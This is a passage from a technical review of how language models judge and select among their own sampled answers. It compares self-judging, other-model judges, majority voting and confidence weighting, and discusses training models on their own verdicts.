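A narrower check worked better. When a second attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, the model turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image and answered it without seeing either earlier answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. As in the comparisons of mathematics solutions, the disagreement helped by showing where to look. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and image questions may produce more shared mistakes than text questions because the model has to see the same detail correctly both times.

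Pombal and colleagues found a related effect in code. They turned each unit test from 177 LiveCodeBench problems into a yes-or-no question about whether a program would pass. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge that it passed if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. The ratio looks large partly because GPT-5 rarely made such errors, and 97% of its verdicts were correct.

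GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot, but among programs that all twelve judges together found about equally hard to assess, the ratio was still between 14 and 15 in the hardest groups. It then dropped to 7, and to 0 in the easiest. The ratio was far lower for other models. It was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen3 model, which was slightly stricter with its own programs than with others'.

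For selection, what counts is how the judge treats wrong samples compared with right ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this as *verifier gain*:

$$\text{Gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 points. If the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, the gain is zero.

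Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with the judge giving a yes-or-no verdict on one answer at a time. Judging helped least when models judged their own answers, more when the judge was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at judging other families' answers but worse at judging their own.

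Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could the checking that reasoning models often do before they finish an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This checking leaves fewer errors for the same model to find when it judges the answers, even if it has no preference for its own work.

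Verifier gain also pools all questions, so a judge that just rejects answers to hard questions would have a positive gain without ranking any question's samples correctly. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by drawing up to ten answers per question until the judge accepted one, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. But the results concern verdicts on one answer at a time, so they don't rule out the improvements that models achieved by comparing their own samples.

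### The more familiar sample

Familiarity is the least tested of the three effects in best-of-n selection. Researchers usually measure it by *perplexity*, the inverse of the length-normalised likelihood. A lower perplexity means a more familiar text. Sample 3 of the invented pool has a likelihood of about 0.86 per token, so its perplexity is 1.16.

The evidence suggests that familiarity is at most a partial cause of self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more to a model's ability to recognise its own output, and to the length of that output, than to perplexity. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese when perplexity was equal.

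*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also attributes little of self-preference to familiarity. Without author labels, the judges' preference for their own selections was no longer significant after controls for quality and for how strict each judge was. The labels changed the scores of identical items, which familiarity can't explain.

All of these tests compared material from different models or in different languages, which differs in many ways besides perplexity. A test for best-of-n selection would take equally correct samples from one model and check whether the judge rates the more probable ones higher. It must control for length and style, which affect both likelihood and ratings. Until someone runs that test, we won't know whether λ in the formula is close to zero or large enough to decide many choices between closely rated samples.

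### Letting another model judge

Replacing the judge is an obvious way to reduce errors that it shares with the generator. Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B write all the samples and compared its own judgments with those of four other models, using twenty rounds of SCORPIO. The larger GPT-OSS-20B did much better:

| Judge of Qwen3.5-4B's samples | HMMT: ranking error | HMMT: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: ranking error | LiveCodeBench: accuracy |
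|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B itself | 0.17 | 67.6% | 0.23 | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.07 | 75.0% | 0.13 | 71.6% |

The 14.6-point gain on LiveCodeBench doesn't measure self-preference, because GPT-OSS-20B differs from Qwen3.5-4B in two ways: it didn't write the samples, and it is a more capable judge. Suppose that the ranking error of judge J on samples from generator G is

$$e_{JG} = a_J + h_G + d\,\mathbb{1}[J = G]$$

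Here $a_J$ reflects the judge's weakness, $h_G$ how hard the samples are to judge, and d the extra error when a model judges itself. Replacing Qwen (Q) with GPT-OSS (O) on Qwen's samples changes the error by

$$e_{QQ} - e_{OQ} = (a_Q - a_O) + d = 0.10$$

If GPT-OSS is the better judge by 0.10, self-judging adds nothing. If the two are equally good, self-judging accounts for the whole difference. To tell these cases apart, both models would also have to judge samples from GPT-OSS:

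$$(e_{QQ} - e_{OQ}) - (e_{QO} - e_{OO}) = 2d$$

For example, if Qwen's error on those samples were 0.08 higher than GPT-OSS's, d would be only 0.01. Buvanesh and colleagues tested only the samples from Qwen. Jin and colleagues used a full design of this kind with six models, but they measured how often the models accepted wrong answers, not how often they ranked right answers above wrong ones.

Results from the other judges suggest that ability explains much of the gain. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the generator's own family, also reduced bias and improved accuracy on both tests. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from another family, had almost the same squared bias on LiveCodeBench as the generator (0.17 compared with 0.18). Using a judge from another family was therefore not much of an advantage by itself on that test, unless Gemma's weaker judgment offset the benefit.

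Qwen and Gemma disagreed on 13.9% of the LiveCodeBench pairs. Only Qwen was right on 6.2% of pairs, and only Gemma on 7.7%. Combining their judgments could therefore remove some errors, but not the ones they share. Qwen misranked about 23% of pairs, and subtracting the 7.7% that Gemma got right leaves roughly 15% that both misranked. Even a rule that always picked the correct judge when they disagreed would leave those errors, which is more than GPT-OSS-20B made by itself.

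Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges does not fully remove self-preference either. The majority verdict of five models from different families showed less of it than the individual verdicts and was at least as accurate. The improvement came mainly from including accurate judges and less from mixing model families.

A stronger judge could also write the answers itself. In the earlier test by Singh and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems when it both wrote and judged 16 solutions to each, compared with 71.6% when it chose among 128 solutions from Qwen3.5-4B. A separate judge makes the most sense when it is much cheaper to run than the generator, or when the generator has skills that the judge lacks but whose results it can still check.

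## What judging adds to majority vote and likelihood

A judge that beats a random choice may still do worse than a program that picks the most common final answer. Once a model has written its samples, counting votes and comparing sequence likelihoods take almost no extra computation, but every judgment takes another model call. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the judge corrects mistakes that majority vote and likelihood leave in place.

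### What a vote returns

Suppose a model gives answer a with probability $\pi_a$ each time it samples. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so

$$\hat{a} \to \arg\max_a \pi_a$$

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a question with two possible answers that a model answers correctly 60% of the time. A vote over forty samples is right 90% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the vote would be wrong 90% of the time.

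The accuracy of majority vote on a benchmark levels off at the share of questions where the model's most common answer is correct. A judge can improve on this only where a wrong answer has the most votes and the right one is among the sampled answers.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured how often majority vote misses a correct answer that the model did produce. They had small open-weight models answer each question four times, using three models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and two on each of the other benchmarks. A selector that always picked a correct answer when there was one would have beaten the vote by 6.1 points on GSM8K, 12.4 on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 17.9 on JEEBench (problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam). With larger models, the gap on GSM8K was only 2.1 points. A judge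 can also lower accuracy by overturning a correct majority.

### How strong a verdict has to be

Let V stand for the vote counts, L for the likelihoods and E for the judge's verdict. The verdict adds something only if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid V, L, E) \neq P(\text{correct} \mid V, L)$$

Even an accurate judge adds nothing to majority vote if it always favours the answer with the most votes, because it is then right exactly as often as the vote.

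Odds show how much a verdict has to add before it changes the choice:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{P(E \mid \text{correct})}{P(E \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

The factor Λ is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how many times more likely the judge is to give this verdict to a correct answer than to an incorrect one.

In the logarithm problem from HMMT, 45 samples reached the correct answer and 67 reached the same wrong one. If the counts serve as prior odds and no other answer is possible, the correct answer has a 40% chance. Now suppose an independent judge, right 70% of the time, favours the answer with 45 votes. Its likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the odds become

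$$45 \times 0.7 : 67 \times 0.3 = 31.5 : 20.1$$

That gives the minority answer a probability of about 61%. The verdict overturns the vote because the judge's ratio of 2.33 is more than 67/45, or 1.49. A judge that is right 55% of the time has a ratio of only 1.22, which leaves the minority answer at 45%. To overturn this vote, a judge has to be right more than about 60% of the time.

A second independent verdict of the same quality would raise the 61% to about 79%. But a second verdict from the same judge usually adds less, because whatever misled the judge once may mislead it again. If the second run repeats the first verdict half the time and judges afresh otherwise, the second verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, and the chance rises only to 67%. If the judge always repeats itself, the chance stays at 61% however many times it runs.

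We also can't assume that a judge that wrote the samples is independent, because it may share the mistake behind the 67 wrong solutions. If it checks a solution by solving the problem from scratch, its verdict amounts to one more vote, which rarely changes the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that replacing one vote in an odd-sized panel of judges can change a yes-or-no majority only if the margin is one. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) extends this to votes on final answers, where replacing one of seven answers can't change the winner if the leading answer is ahead by three or more votes.

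Real vote counts don't translate directly into odds. On the GSM8K questions that Agrawal and colleagues used for calibration, an answer with one of the four votes was correct 9.7% of the time, an answer with two votes 51.1%, and an answer with three votes 77.8%. They require Λ to exceed the ratio of the two answers' odds, which is 32.4 for overturning a 3–1 vote, 9.7 for choosing a single-vote answer in a 2–1–1 split, and 1 for a tie.

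This rule is stricter than it needs to be, because at most one of the two answers can be right, so evidence for one also counts against the other. Comparing the probabilities directly lowers the threshold to about 8 for a 3–1 vote (0.778/0.097) and about 5 for a 2–1–1 split. Agrawal and colleagues' results fit these lower figures. On MATH-500, their rule set the threshold for 3–1 votes at 27.9 and the judge's ratio was 11.8, yet all five of the 3–1 votes that the judge overturned became correct.

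### Models judging against their own votes

In that experiment, the judge received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It had to quote the facts each solution relied on, check them against the problem, and label the solution sound or flawed. If it labeled none of them sound, the majority answer was used. The judge was either the model that wrote the samples or the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The bottom rows add a perfect selector and a version in which gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely and named its choice.

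| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| The model checks its own samples | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b makes the same checks | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect selector | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The same prompt lowered accuracy when models judged their own solutions and raised it when gpt-oss-120b was the judge, although the self-judging loss on JEEBench could be chance. The likelihood ratios explain the difference. When a model called one of its own solutions sound, the ratio was only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too low to do more than break a tie. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratios were 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

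The small models often identified the right sentence but misinterpreted it. One problem included a payment of "$4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first 4 times". One model quoted these words exactly, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

These results come from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about whether a strong model can judge its own work. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b answers the original questions itself. If it does better than every selector, a user with access to it has little reason to choose among a small model's samples.

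Older models did poorly at picking the best of their own answers, even compared with a random choice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models from Phi-3-mini to GPT-4 Turbo answer mathematics, trivia and chat questions several times, then pick their best answer. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answer was not significantly better than a random one. Compared with a random choice, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 78.8% on GSM8K, while Llama-2-7B's fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. Scoring each answer separately made little difference.

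A non-significant result doesn't show that the models had no ability to choose. The 54 include Llama-2-70B's gain of 2.2 points on GSM8K, which wasn't significant. In the main tests, the models also had to pick an answer by number without being shown how to reason about the choice, although adding worked reasoning to the prompt didn't change the overall finding. Later models that reason before judging have done much better. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, clearly improved on its first samples when it compared its own programs in pairs.

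In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared judging with majority vote, the harder baseline. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 each wrote eight solutions to each of 150 questions per benchmark. Each model then saw its eight solutions in one prompt and picked the best, while a program counted the final answers in the same eight to find the most common one.

| Model | GSM8K: model picks | GSM8K: count | MATH-500: model picks | MATH-500: count |
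|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Majority vote did best in all six tests, but with the 7B model the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Position bias partly explains why the smaller models judged poorly, as the 1.5B model chose the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time. Mirzaei tested only one listwise prompt, so scoring each solution alone or comparing them in pairs might have worked better.

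*Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) found the same result in visual mathematics for models trained with reinforcement learning. The models, which read both images and text, answered geometry questions, and majority vote over four or eight answers consistently beat letting the model choose the best one. Giving the judge the image didn't necessarily help. As in the tests on medical images, a model may repeat its own mistake when it judges.

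Some methods appear to beat majority vote only because the comparison is unfair. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) tests a rule that favours answers a model also gives to cropped or altered versions of an image. On questions about text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.4% with majority vote and 86.2% with the rule, but the vote used only answers produced with long written reasoning, while the rule also used short answers. When the same number of short answers about the unaltered image were added to the vote, it scored 87.6%, so the gain came from the short format and the altered images added nothing.

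### Asking for the most consistent sample

Majority voting requires final answers that a program can match. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the program with a model, which reads all of its own samples in one prompt and picks the most consistent one. Judging which sample agrees best with the others is usually easier than judging which one is right.

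With eight samples, universal self-consistency was about as accurate as majority vote. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L reached 90.2% with universal self-consistency and 90.4% with voting, and GPT-3.5 reached 77.8% and 78.5%. Shuffling the samples changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy very little. But its accuracy on GSM8K fell with sixteen samples, perhaps because models count imperfectly and have trouble with long prompts.

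Agreement with the vote is a good sign for a substitute, but it also means that the method adds little where a program can count. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared the two with ten samples on six sets of short-answer questions:

| Model that wrote and chose | Majority vote | Universal self-consistency | Extra time for the choice |
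|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 67.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 75.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 82.5% | 9.7% |

The largest model did almost as well as the majority vote but needed one more long call. Agrawal and colleagues also found no significant improvement over voting on any of their three benchmarks.

### Adding confidence to the votes

A program can also keep the vote and give some samples more weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues had each model rate its confidence $c_i$ in each of its own samples, then chose

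$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\,\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{c_j/T}}$$

The constant T, called a temperature, sets the balance between votes and confidence. When T is very large, all samples have the same weight and the rule is a plain vote. When T is close to zero, only the most confident sample counts.

Suppose that samples 4 and 8 in the invented pool had ended in 52 but kept their ratings of 9 and 8. The wrong answer, 52, would then have four votes, rated 6, 9, 7 and 8, and the right answer, 46, would have three, rated 9, 9 and 8. The wrong answer wins at T = 10, with 50% of the weight against 42%. The right answer wins at T = 1, with 60% against 40%. Adding up the ratings would make 52 win by 30 to 26, because each extra vote adds several points.

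Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model and each kind of rating on a tenth of the data. With P(True) as the rating, a weighted vote over ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer samples. Each rating took only about twenty extra input tokens and one output token, because the software could reuse its earlier computation on the sample. Weighting by length-normalised likelihood needed 31% fewer samples than a plain vote, and weighting by a bare 0 or 1 from the model needed 10% fewer. The methods that most often ranked correct samples above incorrect ones for the same question also reduced the number of samples the most.

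These savings look larger than the gains in accuracy. With ten samples each, P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. Once a vote is close to its plateau, gaining the last point takes many more samples, so even a small improvement saves many samples. P(True) worked better than the likelihood as a weight, which is some evidence that a short self-judgment contains information about correctness that the likelihood doesn't.

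Some confidence measures need no judgment at all. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written at each step, including those it didn't choose. For a sample of K tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{KV}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

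The measure is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more concentrated. With a vocabulary of four, a step with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.05, while one with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 2.08.

Self-certainty alone was a worse guide than the vote. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7% over four benchmarks when the program chose its most certain sample and 56.2% when it counted votes. Kang and colleagues then combined the two with a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for rank. The sample with the r-th highest self-certainty contributes

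$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes to its answer. Setting p to 0 gives a plain vote, and a very large p leaves the decision to the top sample. The best setting averaged 56.5%, about a third of a point above the vote. Because the Borda count uses only ranks, one sample with an extreme score can't dominate.

*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence scores between samples with rival answers. For answers u and v, $Y_{uv}$ is the share of sample pairs in which the sample for u is more confident, minus the share in which the sample for v is. The method averages $Y_{uv}$ over u's rivals, giving more weight to those with more votes, to get $s_u$. It then multiplies u's vote count by $e^{s_u}$.

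If 1/576 and 576 were the only two answers to the logarithm problem, the answer with 45 votes would beat the one with 67 once $e^{2Y}$ exceeded 1.49. For that to happen, the correct samples would have to be the more confident ones in about 60% of the pairs. Since Y can't exceed 1, the method can never overturn a majority of more than about 7.4 to 1.

Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, this raised accuracy by about 2% on average over the corresponding votes. Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode went from 69.5% to 75.0% on the 2024 AIME contest with 32 samples. Choosing the sample with the lowest perplexity, and so the highest length-normalised likelihood, gave only 36.0%. Likelihood was also unreliable in older experiments by Ren and colleagues, so it seems best as a supplement to the vote.

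A separately trained judge can also add to majority vote. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to read a solution and output a single score, without writing any reasoning. It judged 32 samples per problem from the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On AIME 2025, choosing the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% accuracy, majority vote gave 66.6%, and combining scores with votes gave 69.1%.

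The combined rule gives each answer its average score $\bar{r}_a$ minus a penalty for having few votes, $n_a$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \left(\bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}\right)$$

With N at 32 and α at 0.5, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer with one vote and 0.11 for one with fifteen. The answer with one vote therefore needs an average score 0.76 higher to win. The penalty guards against choosing a rare wrong solution that gets a very high score. The judging added only 2% to the compute used to write the samples.

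Training a model to verify its own answers can also make its judgments more useful as a supplement to voting. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that, after such training, adding the model's verification scores to its votes consistently improved accuracy.

### Spending the same compute on more samples

A comparison on a fixed set of samples treats the judging as free. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked what voting could achieve if it had the judge's compute as well. If a judgment takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, writing S solutions and judging each V times costs as much as

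$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

solutions. Their fine-tuned judges used up to twice as many tokens as the solver, so 32 judgments of each solution made it 65 times as expensive. Eight solutions judged in this way cost as much as 520 solutions with no judging.

The table shows the compute judging needed as a multiple of the compute voting needed to reach its best accuracy. In each row, the same base model wrote and judged the solutions, but Singhi and colleagues had fine-tuned the judges in the first two rows on verifications written by GPT-4o.

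| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute for a gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Judging beat majority vote only at budgets where more votes no longer helped. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting accuracy levelled off at about 128 samples. The gains from judging were largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned judge was almost twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times the compute.

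Even at large budgets, the best split favoured new solutions over more judgments of each. As the budget $C$ grew, the best number of solutions rose in proportion to $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of judgments per solution rose in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. A tenfold budget therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many judgments of each.

In Mirzaei's test on small models, majority voting beat the model's own pick by 4.9 to 14.1 points at 1.5B and 3B parameters when both methods generated the same number of tokens. At 7B, voting led by about 2.5 points, which could be chance.

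Later evidence weakens the case against judging but doesn't reverse it. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, needed the smallest budget to beat voting. Singhi and colleagues also scored each solution alone, the format that did worse than comparison in most direct tests on mathematics and code. In the logarithm problem, comparing solutions exposed a mistake that more votes or more separate scores would not have corrected.

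A fair test of a comparative judge would also give majority vote as many extra samples as the tournament's compute allows, but most studies of tournaments report gains over a single sample or over separate scores. Because current models write long solutions, a short verdict can take little compute compared with another attempt, but a judge that reasons at length can use more compute than writing the solution did. When Montgomery and colleagues had a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters check 32 solutions once each, the checks took over 50% more compute than writing the solutions.

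### When a program can't count the answers

Correct programs rarely match line by line, but a system can run them on the same inputs and take a majority vote on their outputs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on database queries was 41.9% for a random sample, 45.6% with this vote, and 45.5% with universal self-consistency, which doesn't run the programs. On Python code for data science, the corresponding figures were 26.8%, 30.3% and 30.1%.

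Later results for code are mixed. In Oh and Lee's experiments, choosing the most consistent program raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 54.5% to 56.9% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 82.3% to 79.9%. On LiveCodeBench, Kang and colleagues found that the same method did worse than a single greedy answer for Llama-3.1-8B but better for a larger Qwen model. Self-certainty beat the greedy answer for both models.

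Selecting for consistency also fails when the most common program has a bug. Judging correctness can work better in such cases, and pairwise comparison clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among its own bug fixes. CAPS merges matching samples before its tournament to guard against common mistakes.

Samples of open-ended text may also hardly differ, which is another problem. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters write up to 64 answers to each of 250 prompts. A separate program converted the answers to vectors that represent their meaning, grouped similar ones, and returned the most central answer of the largest group. This works like a vote on meaning and needs no judge.

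On mathematics problems, where the program grouped the final answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 29 points depending on the model. On open-ended prompts, GPT-4o-mini graded the chosen answer at most 0.30 points higher than a single sample on a ten-point scale. The gain was small because the answers varied little. On a typical prompt, 97% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell into one group. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and differed only in which factors they listed.

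Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may be the cause. Before that training, the same model put only 38% of its answers in the largest group. Raising the temperature brought back some variety but lowered quality by 0.81 points, more than voting could recover.

Ahmed and Elafifi also tried returning the longest answer, a useful check because judges often favour length. This did no better than a single sample on any part of the benchmark. Universal self-consistency was erratic. On open-ended prompts, it gained 0.33 points with eight samples but showed no measurable gain with 64. On mathematics, with sixteen samples, it did 12 points worse than a single sample.

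Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the samples limit how well selection can do, because a simpler rule without grouping did just as well. But both rules look for the typical answer. The program would group answers that share a framing even if they differ in accuracy or useful detail. The study didn't test a judge that looks for the best answer, and other experiments suggest that such a judge can make more use of the samples. When Chen and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the overlap with expert summaries of government reports rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard measure of shared words. Zhang and colleagues' judges also gained more as the pool of answers grew, although they had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain.

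### Conditions for judging

| Condition | Effect of judging | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All samples give the same answer | Redundant | Every choice returns that answer |
| The vote is tied or close, and the judge can tell the rival answers apart | Helps | A likelihood ratio a little above 1 is enough |
| One answer has a large majority, and the judge is weak | Harms | The judge overturns more correct majorities than wrong ones |
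| The most common answer is wrong, and comparison exposes the mistake | Helps | More votes only strengthen the wrong answer |
| The judge repeats the mistake behind the most common answer | Redundant or harms | Its verdict adds no independent evidence |
| The judge looks for the most consistent answer, and a program can count answers | Redundant, and harms with some small models | The judge is an expensive and imperfect counter |
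| Confidence scores adjust the votes instead of replacing them | Helps slightly | The vote limits the damage from a bad score |
| The budget is small, and accuracy still rises with more votes | Harms, at equal compute | New samples improve accuracy more than judgments do |
| Voting has levelled off, and correct answers remain in the minority | Helps, if the budget is large | More samples no longer change the result |
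| Programs or patches differ in quality, and no tests are available | Helps, with a capable judge | Voting has no simple way to count them |
| Open-ended answers are nearly identical | Redundant | No choice can improve the result much |

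## Training on a model's judgments of its own samples

Developers can also train a model on its verdicts about its own samples. They can use the verdicts as rewards, so that the model writes more of what it rated highly. They can also train the model to give verdicts that match known outcomes, such as test results.

A wrong verdict does more damage as a training reward than in best-of-n selection, where it spoils only one answer. Training on it changes the model's later answers and, because the same model is the judge, can change its later verdicts too.

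### From verdicts to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers to a question, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. Many current methods compare each reward with the average for the same question. If sample i of K has the reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in selection, only differences between scores for the same question matter. If a judge gives every sample for a question a 10, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

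Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs instead. Let $g(y)$ be a sample's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under a fixed earlier copy. For a preferred sample $y_w$ and a rejected sample $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

Here τ is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss falls as the preferred sample gains probability relative to the rejected one.

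A judge can supply such pairs by comparing samples directly. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model picked the better of two answers according to written principles. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, count it among the methods that use AI feedback to reduce the need for human labels.

Pointwise scores can also produce preference pairs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write and score several answers to each prompt. A program then built the pairs from the scores. After three iterations of the method, the model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for chat answers. It also became better at judging answers.

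*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that the method did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. Scores for whole answers can mislead. In the invented pool of eight samples, sample 4 (answer 47) is rated 9 and sample 7 (answer 48) is rated 3, so a program could pair them and train the model to prefer 47 to 48, although both are wrong.

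When samples' final answers can match, a majority vote can provide the reward, so the model doesn't have to judge its samples. *TTRL* (2025) gives a sample a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. In the invented pool, samples 1, 3 and 5 would get a 1. The trained model can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, probably because what it learns from questions where the vote is right helps it on other questions.

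### Comparisons as rewards

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes comparative self-judging at a large scale. The developers used tests and answer keys where they had them. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 wrote several responses and ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

K2 compared the responses against three kinds of criteria. The first kind was general and covered clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Human annotators wrote the second kind for particular instructions. The third kind banned tricks that might bias the judge, such as opening with a compliment or explaining why the response is good.

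The developers first used existing preference data to teach K2 to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this would also improve its judgment on tasks without them. K2 later won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard benchmark. That figure reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much the self-judging contributed.

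A comparison can also add detail to a reward that only separates right from wrong. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound recordings. The model compares each of its samples with all the others, and the method adds the sample's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, to the outcome reward with equal weight. Equal weight is risky because, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong sample that wins every comparison gets the same total as a right sample that loses them all.

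Wu, Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) by limiting the size of the extra reward. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each made eight attempts at every software bug, and tests decided which attempts passed. Each model then compared only its failed attempts, looking for progress such as finding the relevant code. The comparisons could raise or lower a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, while a passing attempt always got 1. They still provide a training signal when all eight attempts fail and the test results alone provide none.

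After 400 training steps, adding the comparisons to the test rewards raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%, or about 13 more bugs fixed. After 270 steps, accuracy was 31.0% with test rewards alone, 33.2% with the comparisons and 30.9% with random extra rewards of the same size. The gain therefore came from the content of the judgments. The comparisons added about 20% to the training time, but 270 steps with them still gave higher accuracy than 400 steps without them.

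During training, the judge also saw a correct patch, which the model didn't have when it made its attempts, so the judgments didn't come from the model's own knowledge alone. Wu and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt alone and ranking a whole group at once. Neither gave a clear improvement, but they didn't tune these versions, so the result is weak evidence that comparing pairs works better.

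### How a persistent bias becomes a training target

Many training methods limit how far the model can move from its earlier version. Under the usual form of that limit, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

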